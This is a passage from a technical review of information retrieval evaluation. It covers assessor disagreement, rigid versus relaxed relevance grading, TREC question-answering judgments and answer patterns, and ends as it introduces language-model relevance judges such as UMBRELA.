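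Without an explanation, the assessors had to guess what the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and this assessor rejected nearly every document. When all four grades were used, kappa between the original assessors and the new ones was only 0.11 to 0.19. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to yes or no, it rose to between 0.28 and 0.31. The two new assessors of a topic agreed more with each other than with the original assessor, perhaps because they had worked under the same conditions.

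The new judgments generally lowered the systems' nDCG@10 (nDCG over the first ten results). Tau with the original ranking averaged 0.879 when Parry and colleagues used only the new assessors, and 0.897 when they mixed in the original judgments as Voorhees had done. Both values are slightly below 0.9, but the paper's conclusion that disagreement doesn't affect the ranking is still fair for the ranking as a whole. It doesn't hold for every system.

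The exceptions were systems that use large language models to rank the passages, and smaller systems distilled from them (trained to imitate their output). Their ranks varied most between judgment sets and often fell. Some frequently swapped places with a neural system of another kind, even though the two had very different average scores. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on one popular collection have fitted new systems to the opinions of its original assessors. This can happen even if a system was never trained on the judgments, because researchers keep the designs that score well and use the best systems to train the next ones.

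The evidence for this is mixed. A system using GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, fell significantly in rank when it reordered results from an old keyword formula, but its rank was more stable when a neural system supplied the initial results. Parry and colleagues attribute that difference to the model's sensitivity to the order in which it receives the passages, which is unrelated to the assessors' opinions. RankZephyr, a smaller model distilled from larger language models, often rose in rank under the new judgments. Both findings are compatible with some overfitting, but they make it hard to say how much of the instability comes from overfitting.

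### Ceilings set by human agreement

Disagreement between assessors may limit a system's measured performance. Voorhees estimated this limit by scoring one assessor's choices against another's and found about 65% precision at 65% recall. She called this a "practical upper bound on retrieval performance" because it is the level at which humans agree with each other. *What is going on here?*, a NIST slide on TREC's results, cites her figure and attributes a ceiling effect to inconsistent judgments.

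Parry and colleagues calculated a similar limit for graded judgments. They sorted the passages for each topic by the new assessors' grades, treated the sorted list as a system's output, and scored it against the original grades. Averaging the two new grades gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81, taking the higher gave 0.79, and taking the lower gave 0.76. The best systems they knew of had reached 0.78 to 0.80, a gap from 0.81 too small to detect with 43 topics. They advise treating any result above 0.81 as possible overfitting. The limit applies only to the top of the list. Among the first 100 results, the assessors' averaged list contained 86% of the relevant passages, while the language-model systems they tested reached 67%.

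Cormack and Grossman reject the assumption behind such ceilings that the official judgments are the truth, and instead treat a judgment as fallible evidence of relevance. Suppose a collection holds 100 truly relevant documents, and each of two assessors accepts 80 of them plus 20 others. If they make their mistakes independently and rarely pick the same wrong document, both accept about 64 of the same documents, so one scores about 64% precision and recall against the other. A perfect system that returns the 100 relevant documents scores 80% on both measures against either assessor. The ceiling of about 64% in this example reflects both assessors' mistakes, so a system that makes fewer mistakes can exceed it.

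They tested this on TREC-4 with Voorhees's own data. One secondary assessor played the user of a program that learns from each verdict and proposes the next document to read. The other settled cases where the user and the program disagreed. The primary assessor's judgments served as the standard. The table gives averages over 98 runs, one for each topic with each secondary assessor as the user.

| Who decides what to return | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
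|---|---|---|---|
| The user, after reading everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| The program alone | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| The user, from the program's selection | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| The user and the program, with a second opinion on disputes | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The combination in the last row has higher precision and recall than a person who reads everything. Its precision is far above 65%, and its recall is 64%. Part of the gain over a single assessor comes from adding a second person's opinion. But that took only about 750 extra readings per topic, and the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed human ceiling.

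The ceiling also depends on how researchers measure it. Projected to the whole TREC-4 pool, one group of secondary assessors would reach 47% precision at 51% recall against the primary assessor, and the other group 40% precision at 62% recall. A single assessor doesn't fully agree with his own earlier judgments either. Cormack and Grossman worked with archivist Roger Christman, who had classified 401,960 emails from a former governor of Virginia. More than two years later, he judged a sample again without seeing his earlier decisions. The overlap between his first and second judgments was 81%, 60% and 64% on the three questions.

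A system may score above the level of agreement between people because it recognises relevance better than a second assessor does, or because it has learned the official assessor's habits. New judgments from other people help to distinguish these causes, since a system that has only learned one person's habits should rank lower under the new judgments. RankZephyr's result is informative because it came close to the assessors on the original judgments and kept its rank on the new ones.

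### Unjudged documents count as wrong

In the TREC-4 experiment and the repetition with neural systems, the second assessors saw only documents already in the pool, so documents outside it counted as wrong in every set of judgments. Repeating the exercise with different assessors therefore will not reveal whether the pool puts a new system at a disadvantage.

Researchers test for that bias separately. Zobel found in 1998 that TREC's pools had missed relevant documents, but that these were spread fairly evenly across the systems and so did little to favour any of them. *Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees, 2020) describes a common check, in which the evaluator pretends that one team never took part. The evaluator removes the relevant documents that only this team found, scores all the systems again, and sees how far the team falls. TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning contests used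 a newer method, which picks further documents to judge as judgments come in. To test this method, researchers left a team out of the entire process. In 5,760 such tests, on those collections and older ones, tau fell below 0.92 only once.

One system can lose many places even when tau is high. In the first round of TREC-COVID, a 2020 contest on searching the coronavirus literature, the organisers had time for only about 8,500 judgments. They later rescored the 143 entries with the second round's judgments added. When the entries were ranked by the share of relevant documents in their top five results, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.945, comfortably above the threshold, but one entry moved 33 places. Ranking by average precision gave a tau of 0.951 and a largest move of 19 places.

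Judging documents outside the pool is also risky, because the pool limits how many irrelevant documents can be wrongly accepted. In TREC's 2009 contest on legal searches, assessors judged a sample of the entire collection. After a second assessor reviewed disputed verdicts, the estimated recall of the best entries on four topics rose from under 20% to about 80%. Cormack and Grossman attribute the low initial estimates to a small false credit rate applied to a huge number of documents. Suppose a system finds 800 of 1,000 relevant documents, and the assessor wrongly accepts 0.5% of 700,000 irrelevant ones. Then 4,500 documents count as relevant, and measured recall drops from 80% to 18%. Other researchers blamed assessor bias instead, but a small error rate could cause such a drop without any bias.

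How much harm a pool does depends largely on how many relevant documents exist. TREC-8, the collection from the 1999 contest, passed its re-test with neural systems, with a tau above 0.99, but the 2021 Deep Learning collection failed. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) explain in *Too Many Relevants* that the 2021 collection was much bigger than its predecessor and that most topics had more relevant documents than the assessors could find within their budget. Many relevant documents probably remain unjudged, so a new system could lose points for finding them. Measures that depend on recall are unreliable even for the systems that contributed to the pool.

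Measures based only on the top of the list avoid most of that problem, but when relevant documents are plentiful, many systems can fill the first ten places with them and reach the maximum score. The scores then don't show which of those systems is better. The usual tests of a collection's quality also fail, because they compare the systems' scores.

A test collection can still rank systems reliably when a large share of the judged documents is relevant. In the complete TREC-COVID collection, assessors accepted almost three quarters of the judged documents for some topics, partly because partial relevance counted, and the rankings still passed stability tests. Voorhees attributes this to strong and varied systems and to a judging effort that covered about 1% of the collection for some topics. Few organisers have the resources to do that for a collection as large as the 2021 one. *Too Many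 Relevants* provisionally recommends defining "relevant" so that it reflects the ranking the organisers want. If dozens of passages answer a query adequately but only a few answer it well, the assessors have to reserve "relevant" for those few before the top ten results can show which system is better.

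## Partly relevant documents and where the line is drawn

A grader who starts to credit near misses changes the standard, whereas second assessors try to apply the original one. In retrieval, when assessors grade documents on several levels, an evaluator can make much the same change by moving the line between "relevant" and "not relevant" while the documents, the grades and the systems' results stay the same.

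### Half of the relevant documents were marginal

TREC counted a document as relevant if it contained a single pertinent sentence, a threshold Järvelin and Kekäläinen criticized as low. Sormunen (2002), in *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, describes a project that re-judged document pools for 38 topics from TREC-7 and TREC-8 on a four-point scale. The scale separated documents with a lot of information about the topic (relevant or highly relevant) from those with little (marginally relevant). About half of the relevant documents were only marginally relevant.

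With that many marginal documents, where the line is drawn could easily determine which of two systems scores higher. Suppose one system has eight relevant documents in its first ten results, six of them marginal, and another has six, one of them marginal. The first system leads 8 to 6 under TREC's rule but trails 2 to 5 if marginal documents don't count.

Demeester and colleagues list Sormunen among the researchers who concluded that disagreement between assessors has only minor effects on comparisons of search engines. But raising the threshold for relevance excludes partly relevant documents from every topic, which puts any system that specialises in finding them at a disadvantage.

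*Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (Voorhees, 2001) tested how systems compare when only highly relevant pages count, using web searches from TREC-9. Assessors graded pages on a three-point scale and also picked the best page for each topic. The systems' relative effectiveness depended on which set of pages counted, and Voorhees concluded that some techniques are better than others at finding highly relevant pages. But scores based on those pages alone can be unstable because there are so few of them. Assessors also often disagreed about the best page, and scores varied widely depending on whose choices were used. A system that ranks higher when only highly relevant pages count may therefore be better at finding them, or it may have been lucky with a small sample.

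### Rigid and relaxed scores side by side

The organisers of NTCIR, a Japanese-run series of retrieval contests, published both strict and lenient scores. *Overview of CLIR Task at the Fourth NTCIR Workshop* (Kishida, Chen and colleagues, 2004) describes the procedure for a contest on searching newspaper articles in four languages. Assessors graded each article as highly relevant, relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. Because the standard scoring program accepts only yes-or-no judgments, the organisers made two judgment files from the same grades. The "rigid" file counts the top two grades as relevant, and the "relaxed" file also counts the partially relevant articles.

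The table shows average scores for entries that searched in the same language as the articles. The score is average precision, averaged over topics. Voorhees also used average precision for TREC-4.

| Language | Entries | Rigid | Relaxed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 52 | 0.199 | 0.247 | 24% |
| Japanese | 58 | 0.326 | 0.425 | 30% |
| Korean | 31 | 0.411 | 0.440 | 7% |
| English | 41 | 0.310 | 0.391 | 26% |

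No single factor converts a rigid score into a relaxed one, and the increase also changes from contest to contest. *Overview of CLIR Task at the Sixth NTCIR Workshop* (Kishida, Chen and colleagues, 2007) reports increases of 39% for Chinese and 20% for Korean. The 50 Chinese topics had 3,380 relevant articles under the rigid rule and 5,441 under the relaxed one, but the extra articles were spread unevenly. One topic went from 18 relevant articles to 83, and another went from 83 to 94.

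A few scores fell under the relaxed rule, because the partially relevant articles that a system misses lower its average precision. One weak Korean entry in 2007 scored 0.022 under the relaxed rule and at least 0.044 under the rigid one. A relaxed rule can also make a perfect score impossible. In 2004, one English topic had more than 1,000 relevant articles under the relaxed rule, but the scoring program credits at most 1,000.

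Sakai's *Another Appendix to New Performance Metrics based on Multigrade Relevance* compares the rankings of entries to an earlier NTCIR contest under rigid and relaxed grading. The number of swapped pairs can be calculated from each tau.

| Language | Entries | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45 | 0.93 | 36 of 990 |
| Japanese | 33 | 0.86 | 38 of 528 |
| English | 24 | 0.96 | 6 of 276 |
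| Korean | 14 | 0.85 | 7 of 91 |

Two of the four values are below Voorhees's threshold of 0.9, and the mean is 0.897. Parry and colleagues got the same average when they mixed new assessors with the original ones. The exact match is a coincidence, because the systems and topics were different, but moving the line between relevant and non-relevant documents seems to change a ranking about as much as changing the assessors does.

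The swaps can change which entry comes first. In the 2007 contest, two of the nine listed Chinese entries that searched with only a topic's short description were well ahead of the rest. An entry from Singapore's Institute for Infocomm Research led one from the University of Neuchâtel by 0.313 to 0.289 on the rigid score, but Neuchâtel led by 0.412 to 0.407 on the relaxed score. Measures that use all the grades also gave different winners, with Singapore first on nDCG and Neuchâtel first on Q-measure.

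### A small amount of credit is still credit

Q-measure extends average precision to several grades. Sakai writes it as

$$Q=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}isrel(r)\,\frac{cg(r)+count(r)}{cig(r)+r}$$

R is the number of documents with any relevant grade, including partially relevant. isrel(r) is 1 if the document at rank r is one of these and 0 otherwise. By rank r, the system has found count(r) relevant documents worth cg(r) points in total, and an ideal list would have collected cig(r) points. Without cg(r) and cig(r), the formula is ordinary average precision under the relaxed rule.

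When the three relevant grades were worth 3, 2 and 1 points, the Q-measure ranking had a mean tau of 0.97 with the relaxed ranking and 0.88 with the rigid one. Sakai then tried 10, 5 and 1 points, so that a partially relevant article got a tenth as many points as a highly relevant one. The Q-measure ranking was still closer to the relaxed one on average, at 0.94 against 0.87. The formula helps explain this, because a partially relevant article counts fully in R and count(r) however few points it gets. An evaluator who wants to ignore near misses has to remove them from the judgment set, because giving them few points doesn't have the same effect.

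The points given to each grade usually have little evidence behind them. In *Binary and graded relevance in IR evaluations*, Kekäläinen (2005) compared how yes-or-no and graded relevance affect the ranking of systems. Demeester and colleagues say that her proposal and a similar one by Voorhees weight the grades by their "speculated or heuristic" importance to users.

### When grade 1 doesn't mean relevant

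An evaluator has to know what a grade means before assigning it points, because the same number can mean different things. In TREC's 2019 Deep Learning contest, the source of the passages that Parry and colleagues re-judged, assessors graded both whole documents and short passages from 0 to 3. NIST explains in a note on the judgments that grade 1 meant "Relevant" for a document but only "Related" for a passage, which meant the passage was on the same general topic but did not answer the question. For the query about types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy, a related passage could be one about cerebral palsy that never mentions speech.

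Yes-or-no measures should therefore count grade 1 as relevant for documents and as not relevant for passages. The standard scoring program doesn't make this distinction by itself, so for passages the evaluator has to either set the threshold to 2 or change every 1 in the judgment file to 0. Anyone who forgets will give full credit to passages that don't answer the question, and the error won't be visible in the score.

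Crediting a passage that is only on the right topic is more lenient than crediting a near miss. "A diet without fresh fruit and vegetables" is a vague answer to a question about the cause of scurvy, but a passage on the history of scurvy may not answer it. If both are given grade 1, they can't be told apart afterwards from their grades.

NIST's instruction covers only yes-or-no measures. A graded measure such as nDCG gives related passages some credit unless the evaluator sets their points to zero, and that credit can decide which system scores higher. Suppose the judgment set for a query has one passage that answers it (grade 2) and two related passages (grade 1). System A returns the answer first, followed by two irrelevant passages. System B returns the two related passages first and the answer third.

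With 2 points for the answer and 1 for a related passage, A's DCG is 2 and B's is 1 + 1 + 2/1.585 = 3.26. Dividing by the ideal order's DCG of 3.63 gives scores of 0.55 for A and 0.90 for B. If related passages get 0 points, A has the ideal order and scores 1, while B drops to 1.26/2 = 0.63.

| Points for grade 1 | Points for grade 2 | nDCG of A | nDCG of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
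| 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

The last row uses another common scheme, in which grade i earns 2^i − 1 points. This gives more weight to high grades, but A still scores below B. If the answer is worth 2 points, the two systems tie when a related passage is worth about 0.37. Above that value B scores higher, even though A is plainly better for someone who wants the answer and reads from the top.

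With the credits that Demeester and colleagues estimated from disagreement on web pages, whether A or B scores higher in the example depends on the user. If grade 2 stands for a highly relevant page and grade 1 for a minimally relevant one, A leads in DCG by 0.29 to 0.25 for a user who wants only top pages, while B leads by 1.48 to 1.01 for a user who accepts anything relevant.

Over many queries, such reversals may cancel out. Demeester and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison of measures in which Sakai found nDCG fairly robust to the choice of points. But the reversals won't cancel out if one system regularly puts related passages first, as it might if it matches the query's words without checking whether the passage answers the query. Evaluators of generated answers face a similar choice when a document supports only part of a claim.

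### Standards that drift during judging

Even when each grade has a written definition, an assessor's standard can shift over hundreds of documents. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), in *Relatively Relevant*, looked for such shifts in TREC's records. Assessors usually judged documents in the order of the collection, so the judgment files roughly preserve the order of their decisions.

The researchers searched for pairs of documents with almost the same wording that one assessor had judged for the same topic. Pairs with different grades were, on average, farther apart in the judging order than pairs with the same grade. Random slips should be equally common whether the two documents were judged close together or far apart. The table gives the average distance, in positions, for two web collections.

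| Grades of the two similar documents | US government pages | General web pages |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 165 | 207 |
| Not relevant and partly relevant | 237 | 510 |
| Partly relevant and highly relevant | 265 | 330 |
| Not relevant and highly relevant | 236 | 221 |

In both collections, the largest shift involved the partly relevant grade. On the general web pages, the boundary between not relevant and partly relevant moved much more than the boundary between partly and highly relevant. The paper's abstract puts the greatest shift at the second boundary, which is true only of the government pages. On the general web pages, pairs graded not relevant and highly relevant were hardly farther apart than consistent pairs, so those contradictions look more like slips.

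A rigid score depends on the boundary between the middle grade and the one above it, and a relaxed score on the boundary with the one below, so neither avoids the problem of where to draw the line. Studies also differ on which boundary people disagree about more. Demeester and colleagues report that their own earlier work found the strongest disagreement at the top grades, while Vakkari and Sormunen found in 2004 that assessors disagreed mainly about less relevant documents.

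Sanderson and colleagues suggest that assessors' standards may drift partly because they know roughly how many relevant documents to expect. TREC avoids topics with too few or too many, and the assessors often helped to develop the topics. They may become stricter after accepting several documents in a row, to keep the total down, and relax after a run of rejections. Judging similar documents between the two members of a pair seems to help assessors stay consistent, since such documents were more common when the assessor had accepted both members than when the assessor had accepted only one.

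To see whether drift affects rankings, the researchers took 60 entries to a 2006 contest on the government pages. They split each topic's relevant documents into the half that the assessor judged first and the half judged later, and ranked the entries by each half. Tau between the two rankings was only 0.493, so about a quarter of the pairs of entries swapped order. When they split the relevant documents at random instead, tau averaged 0.752 over 50 trials and was clearly higher than 0.493 in every trial.

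Drift may not explain the whole difference. Most of the PDF files in this collection come late in the judging order and most ordinary web pages come early, so systems that handle PDF files well would do better on the later half even if the assessors had never changed their standard. The researchers allowed for this in another test by comparing only files of the same type, but they don't describe doing so for the rankings.

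## Question answering at TREC: five answers and three assessors

In 1999 TREC-8 included the first round of a contest in which systems had to return answers instead of documents. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) calls it the first large-scale evaluation of question-answering systems that weren't limited to one subject. Judging answers to a question such as "Who invented the paper clip?" seems to leave assessors less room for opinion than judging whether a newspaper article is relevant. Voorhees and her NIST colleague Dawn Tice used this first round to find out whether assessors would agree about answers, and whether any disagreement would change the ranking of systems.

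The study covered 198 questions and 41 runs, where a run is one complete set of answers from a system. For each question, a run contained up to five answers, ranked best first. Each answer was a snippet of at most 50 or 250 characters, depending on the category, with the document it came from. Assessors decided whether each snippet contained the answer, and the run earned the reciprocal rank of the first snippet they accepted. Three assessors judged every question independently, and NIST combined their verdicts into an official, adjudicated judgment set.

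### Disagreements about facts

Assessors disagreed even on simple questions. For the date French revolutionaries stormed the Bastille, some accepted "July 14", others accepted "1789", and all accepted the full date. For Harry Truman's birthplace, some accepted "Missouri" while others wanted the town, Lamar. Voorhees and Tice regard such differences as legitimate. Someone planning a Bastille Day party needs the day, and a student drawing a timeline of the century needs the year, so assessors can't decide which short answer is good enough just by looking up the fact.

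The assessors disagreed on only 6% of the snippets, but that figure understates their disagreement because most snippets were obviously wrong. The average overlap among the three was 0.641. Together, these figures imply that out of 1,000 snippets, all three assessors accepted about 107, split on 60 and rejected 833. They therefore disagreed on more than a third of the snippets that at least one assessor accepted.

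That is still much better agreement than in the same kind of experiment on documents. Overlap between two assessors on TREC-4 was 0.42 to 0.49, and adding a third assessor can only lower it.

### One run, many scores

As in the TREC-4 experiment, the researchers built many judgment sets by using one assessor's judgments for each question. NIST's slide *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* gives the sample size as 100,003 and lists four more sets that combine all three assessors' opinions: the adjudicated set, a strict majority, and the union and intersection of the snippets they accepted.

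The best run scored 0.660 on the official judgments. Across the single-assessor sets, the same answers scored from 0.564 to 0.676. A team from Southern Methodist University scored 0.645 with its longer snippets, 1.5 points behind, so the choice of assessors could change the best run's score by several times its lead over that team.

The ranking of the runs varied much less than their scores, as it had for documents. The table compares three kinds of judgment set with the official one. The 41 runs make 820 pairs, and the last column was calculated assuming no ties.

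| Judgment set | Kendall's tau with the official ranking | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Union (lenient) | 0.978 | 9 |
| One assessor per question, on average | 0.956 | 18 |
| Intersection (strict) | 0.915 | 35 |

All three values are above Voorhees's threshold of 0.9, but the strict set produced about four times as many swapped pairs as the lenient one. Carterette and Soboroff found the reverse in their simulations, where optimistic assessors did more harm than pessimistic ones.

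The most likely reason is that real assessors accepted far fewer wrong items than a simulated optimistic assessor, which accepts irrelevant documents in large numbers. In the question-answering study, all three assessors rejected the great majority of wrong snippets, so even counting a snippet as correct if any assessor accepted it could add credit only on the disputed 6%. Those were mostly close calls like "July 14" rather than random errors.

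The official set also seems to have been closer to the lenient extreme, because the best run's official score is near the top of its range. In a large random sample, the highest and lowest scores should be about equally far from the average, so the average was probably about 0.62, four points below the official score. The intersection, by contrast, drops a snippet if a single assessor is strict or careless. If it drops every snippet for a question, that question no longer helps to distinguish the runs.

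Part of the explanation is that reciprocal rank depends only on the first accepted snippet, so accepting another one can never lower a run's score, although it can under average precision.

As with documents, though, the union is only a mild form of leniency, since nobody asked the assessors to let near misses through.

### Five guesses but no lists

NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* lists "no distracting information" among its criteria for answers, which it carried over from the first year. A snippet that listed several names without indicating which was the answer counted as wrong, even if the right name was among them. But a run could put each name in its own snippet, up to five, and get credit for the right one.

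Suppose a system has narrowed the inventor of the paper clip down to five people but can't tell which is right. If it puts all five names into one snippet, it scores 0. If it could make only one guess, it would score 0.2 on average. If it returns the five names as separate answers in random order, its expected score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or 0.46, even though the reader learns the same thing as from the single snippet.

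A longer length limit also made scoring more lenient, because a longer snippet is more likely to contain the answer. The abstracts in NIST's *Proceedings* (1999) and *Proceedings* (2000) give a few teams' scores in both length categories, and the averages for 2000 can be worked out from one team's remark about how far below them it scored.

| | Short snippets | Long snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Methodist University, 1999 | 0.555 | 0.645 |
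| NTT DATA, 2000 | 0.231 | 0.391 |
| CL Research, best runs, 2000 | 0.135 | 0.296 |
| All runs on average, 2000 | 0.218 | 0.350 |

Scores were 9 to 16 points higher when longer answers were allowed, and CL Research's score more than doubled. These are separate runs that may have differed in more than length, so the table shows the effect only roughly. In 2000, NTT DATA was about ten points ahead of CL Research in both categories.

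A mean reciprocal rank is also easy to misread. CL Research scored 0.281 in 1999 and interpreted this as giving a correct sentence in fourth place on average. A system that puts a right answer first on 28% of the questions and finds nothing for the rest gets almost the same score. Someone who reads only the first answer would find this system far more useful than one that is always right in fourth place.

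### Comparative and absolute scores

Voorhees and Tice distinguish between two kinds of evaluation. In a comparative evaluation, the assessors stand in for users. Each applies their own idea of a sufficient answer, and only the order of the systems matters. An absolute score requires an answer key, so someone has to decide in advance whether "Missouri" is enough for Truman's birthplace. Everyone who scores a run with the key then gets the same number, but some users would disagree with that decision, whichever way it went.

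By this distinction, the best system's 0.660 is one of many scores that reasonable assessors could have given it, not a measurement of how many questions it could answer. The study established that most of those assessors would have ranked the runs in nearly the same order.

The 2000 results show why the ranking of systems is safer to quote than their scores. The best system, Southern Methodist University's Falcon, answered about 65% of the questions, slightly below the best scores of 1999. In NIST's 2000 proceedings, Voorhees nevertheless describes this as a very significant improvement. The 1999 questions had been written for the contest, while those of 2000 came from real users and were considerably harder. The next best systems answered only about 42% of them. Falcon's 23-point lead over systems that faced the same questions is better evidence of its quality than the small drop from the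 previous year.

Comparisons are also limited, because the best system in a group can still be one that nobody would want to use. The TREC-8 evaluation found no serious flaw in the method but suggested redefining the task to be closer to what actual users do.

### Why the judgments couldn't be reused

If a new search system returns a document that TREC's assessors have already judged, a program can recognise it by its identifier and look up the verdict. For question answering, the assessors judged whole answer snippets, which have no identifiers, and two systems very rarely return exactly the same one. TREC warns that it is very difficult for a program to tell whether the difference between a new snippet and a judged one affects its correctness. For example, "Born in Lamar, Missouri" and "Truman, born in Lamar, Missouri" are different strings with the same answer, but adding "not" to either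 would make it wrong.

Teams needed such a program to test improvements without waiting a year for the next contest. A team from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Ottawa had a more urgent reason. In its abstract, the team blames a stray sorting function for making a score of 0.52 look much like 0, and describes using NIST's judgment file to score newly proposed answers automatically.

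Voorhees and Tice partly solved the problem by writing answer patterns by hand. A pattern describes the wording of an acceptable answer, and the program accepts any snippet that matches it. For the Bastille question, a pattern might match any snippet containing "1789".

The patterns ranked the runs much as the assessors had, with a tau of 0.96. That is about 16 swapped pairs out of 820, slightly fewer than a single assessor per question caused on average. But the patterns accepted whole classes of wrong answers, which raised the score of one run outside the original judgments from 0.432 to 0.467. A pattern for "Missouri", for example, would also match every snippet about a speech Truman gave there.

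Some of an assessor's errors cancel out over many questions, because an assessor who misjudges one snippet may judge the next correctly, but a pattern repeats its error on every snippet of the same kind. If a new system tends to return the right sort of word from the wrong sentence, its false credit grows with each question. The tau of 0.96 does not reflect this problem, since it comes from runs whose snippets the assessors had already seen when the patterns were written. Someone who relied on the patterns while developing a system could mistake a 3.5-point gain in false credit for progress.

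Pattern matching also doesn't check whether the document that comes with an answer supports it. TREC notes that pattern-based scores therefore don't have separate strict and lenient versions, a distinction it introduced in 2000.

### From snippets to exact answers

In 1999, the track's first year, assessors marked snippets only as correct or incorrect. NIST's *Changes from TREC-8 Track* lists a new requirement for 2000 that the document must support the answer. In an example from University of Cambridge lecture slides, the question is who Ferdinand Marcos's wife was. A document that mentions "Ferdinand Marcos and his wife Imelda" supports the answer, but one that says Imelda really liked shoes doesn't. Only the lenient score still credited correct answers that their documents didn't support, which kept it close to the 1999 rule.

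Even under strict scoring, NIST's criteria accepted a false answer if the document, such as a newspaper article, contained the same error. The strict standard tested whether a reader could verify the answer in the document, which protects against lucky guesses.

The contest had also grown to 682 scored questions, each with an average of 309 distinct pairs of snippet and document to judge, or about 211,000 judgments in total. NIST went back to using one assessor per question, which the 1999 results justify when the goal is to rank systems. According to NIST's *QA Judgments*, the same assessor judged all the variants of a question to limit inconsistency.

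NIST had planned to require exact answers in 2000 as well, but NIST's *TREC-9 Track Specifics* reports that it gave up because it couldn't find a reasonable definition. By 2001 the lack of one had become a problem. Assessors accepted all of the following snippets as answers to the question of which US river people call the Big Muddy:

- the Mississippi
- Known as Big Muddy, the Mississippi is the longest
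- has brought the Mississippi to its lowest
- Southeast;Mississippi;Mark Twain;officials began

The last answer is a string of disconnected words, but it presumably didn't break the rule against rival answers, because Mark Twain isn't a river. All four answers earned the same credit.

In 2002 the rules changed so that each run gave one response per question. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, describes the required string as "nothing more or less than an answer". NIST still had no formal definition of an exact answer, so it gave the assessors some guidance and left them to judge. "Mississippi river" was acceptable, although "river" is redundant, but "Mississippi in" was not. A correct answer with its justification attached was also unacceptable, even if a reader might have found it helpful.

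Assessors could now choose among four verdicts: wrong, unsupported, inexact and right. Only "right" earned credit. In *Evaluating the Evaluation*, Voorhees tested how consistently people used these verdicts by having three assessors judge the responses to each of the 500 questions. They disagreed on 1,886 of the 15,948 responses, or 11.8%. But all three judged most responses wrong, and they disagreed on about half of the remaining 3,725.

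| Verdicts in dispute | Responses | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Right or inexact | 619 | 33% |
| Right or wrong | 341 | 18% |
| Wrong or unsupported | 232 | 12% |
| Right or unsupported | 228 | 12% |
| Wrong or inexact | 227 | 12% |
| Unsupported or inexact | 44 | 2% |
| Three different verdicts | 195 | 10% |

At least one assessor chose "inexact" in 1,053 of the 1,886 disputes. But Voorhees found that most of the disputes between "right" and "inexact" were the same disagreements about detail that assessors had before the "inexact" label was introduced. When the question was whom Tom Cruise was married to, some assessors accepted "Kidman" and others marked it inexact because the first name was missing. Some accepted "actress Nicole Kidman", while others found it too long.

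In 537 of the disagreements, about 28%, none of the three assessors had chosen "right", so the disagreement had no effect on the score. If the correct date is April 20, 1999, the system gets no credit for April 19 whether an assessor calls it wrong or inexact. On the other 1,349 responses, whether the system got credit depended on which assessor judged it. All three assessors agreed on 1,839 of the responses that weren't unanimously wrong. Even if all of those had been judged right, the overlap for "right" would be at most 0.58, compared with an average of 0.641 for snippets in 1999. The stricter rule doesn't seem to have made the assessors more consistent.

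### Less to go on

The 2002 contest also had a new score. Each run listed its 500 responses in order of confidence, and the confidence-weighted score rewarded systems that put their correct answers first. For Q questions, it is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{\text{number correct among the first } i}{i}$$

Suppose two systems each answer two out of four questions correctly. The system that puts its correct answers at the top scores (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2)/4 = 0.79, while the one that puts them at the bottom scores (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/2)/4 = 0.21. Order also affected the real ranking, where one run that answered 54.2% of the questions correctly finished ahead of another that answered 58.0%, or 19 more questions.

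The same weighting makes disagreements between assessors matter more at the top of the list. With 500 questions, changing the verdict on a system's most confident response moves its score by about 1.4 points, compared with 0.2 points if the score were the plain percentage of correct answers.

Voorhees ranked the runs with each of three single-assessor judgment sets and with the adjudicated set, and compared the rankings. The average tau was 0.930 for the confidence-weighted score and 0.945 for the plain count, slightly lower than the 0.956 in 1999 and 0.967 in 2001. She expected some drop, since one response per question carries less information than five. She considers both values acceptable but points out that no threshold for tau can guarantee a good evaluation, because tau depends on which runs are compared.

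Voorhees compared the three single-assessor rankings with the official one and counted 177 swaps under the confidence-weighted score. The two runs differed by at least 0.05 on the official judgments in only four of those swaps, and by 0.07 or more in none.

She then measured how often the choice of questions would change the order of the runs. She drew two separate random sets of questions, checked whether both favoured the same run, and repeated this for every pair of runs and for set sizes up to 250. Extrapolated to 500 questions, the results implied that a gap of 0.05 would favour the wrong run about 8% of the time, and that the error rate would fall below 5% only when the gap reached 0.07. Differences between assessors therefore changed the order only of runs that were too close to separate anyway. By this standard, the ten best teams' runs included two groups, one of three runs and one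 of five, within which the runs were effectively tied.

In 2002, lenient grading could even lower a system's score. Forty-six questions had no known answer in the collection, so the correct response was "NIL". A system that returned NIL for every question would have scored 9.2% on the plain count. But NIL was correct only if no run had found a right answer, so if an assessor accepted one run's near miss on such a question, every run that had answered NIL lost its credit.

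Shorter answers didn't make the judgments reusable. Voorhees concluded that neither the snippet contests nor the 2002 contest had produced a collection that could accurately score a run the assessors hadn't seen. For example, a new system might answer "Ms. Kidman" when the judgment file covers only "Kidman" and "actress Nicole Kidman", and the original assessors disagreed about both of those.

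## Language models as assessors of documents and answers

TREC's assessors could judge only the answers they were given, so their judgments were of little use for scoring later systems. A model judge can grade a new answer immediately and cheaply. Researchers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, reported that since late 2022 they had used language models together with expert labellers for most of their offline measurements. They found the models about as accurate as people at predicting what searchers prefer, but released no software.

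Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Bing's method as UMBRELA, an open-source tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool gives the model a query, a passage and the four grades from TREC's Deep Learning contests. The model's instructions are to consider what the searcher probably wanted, rate how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then choose a grade from 0 to 3.

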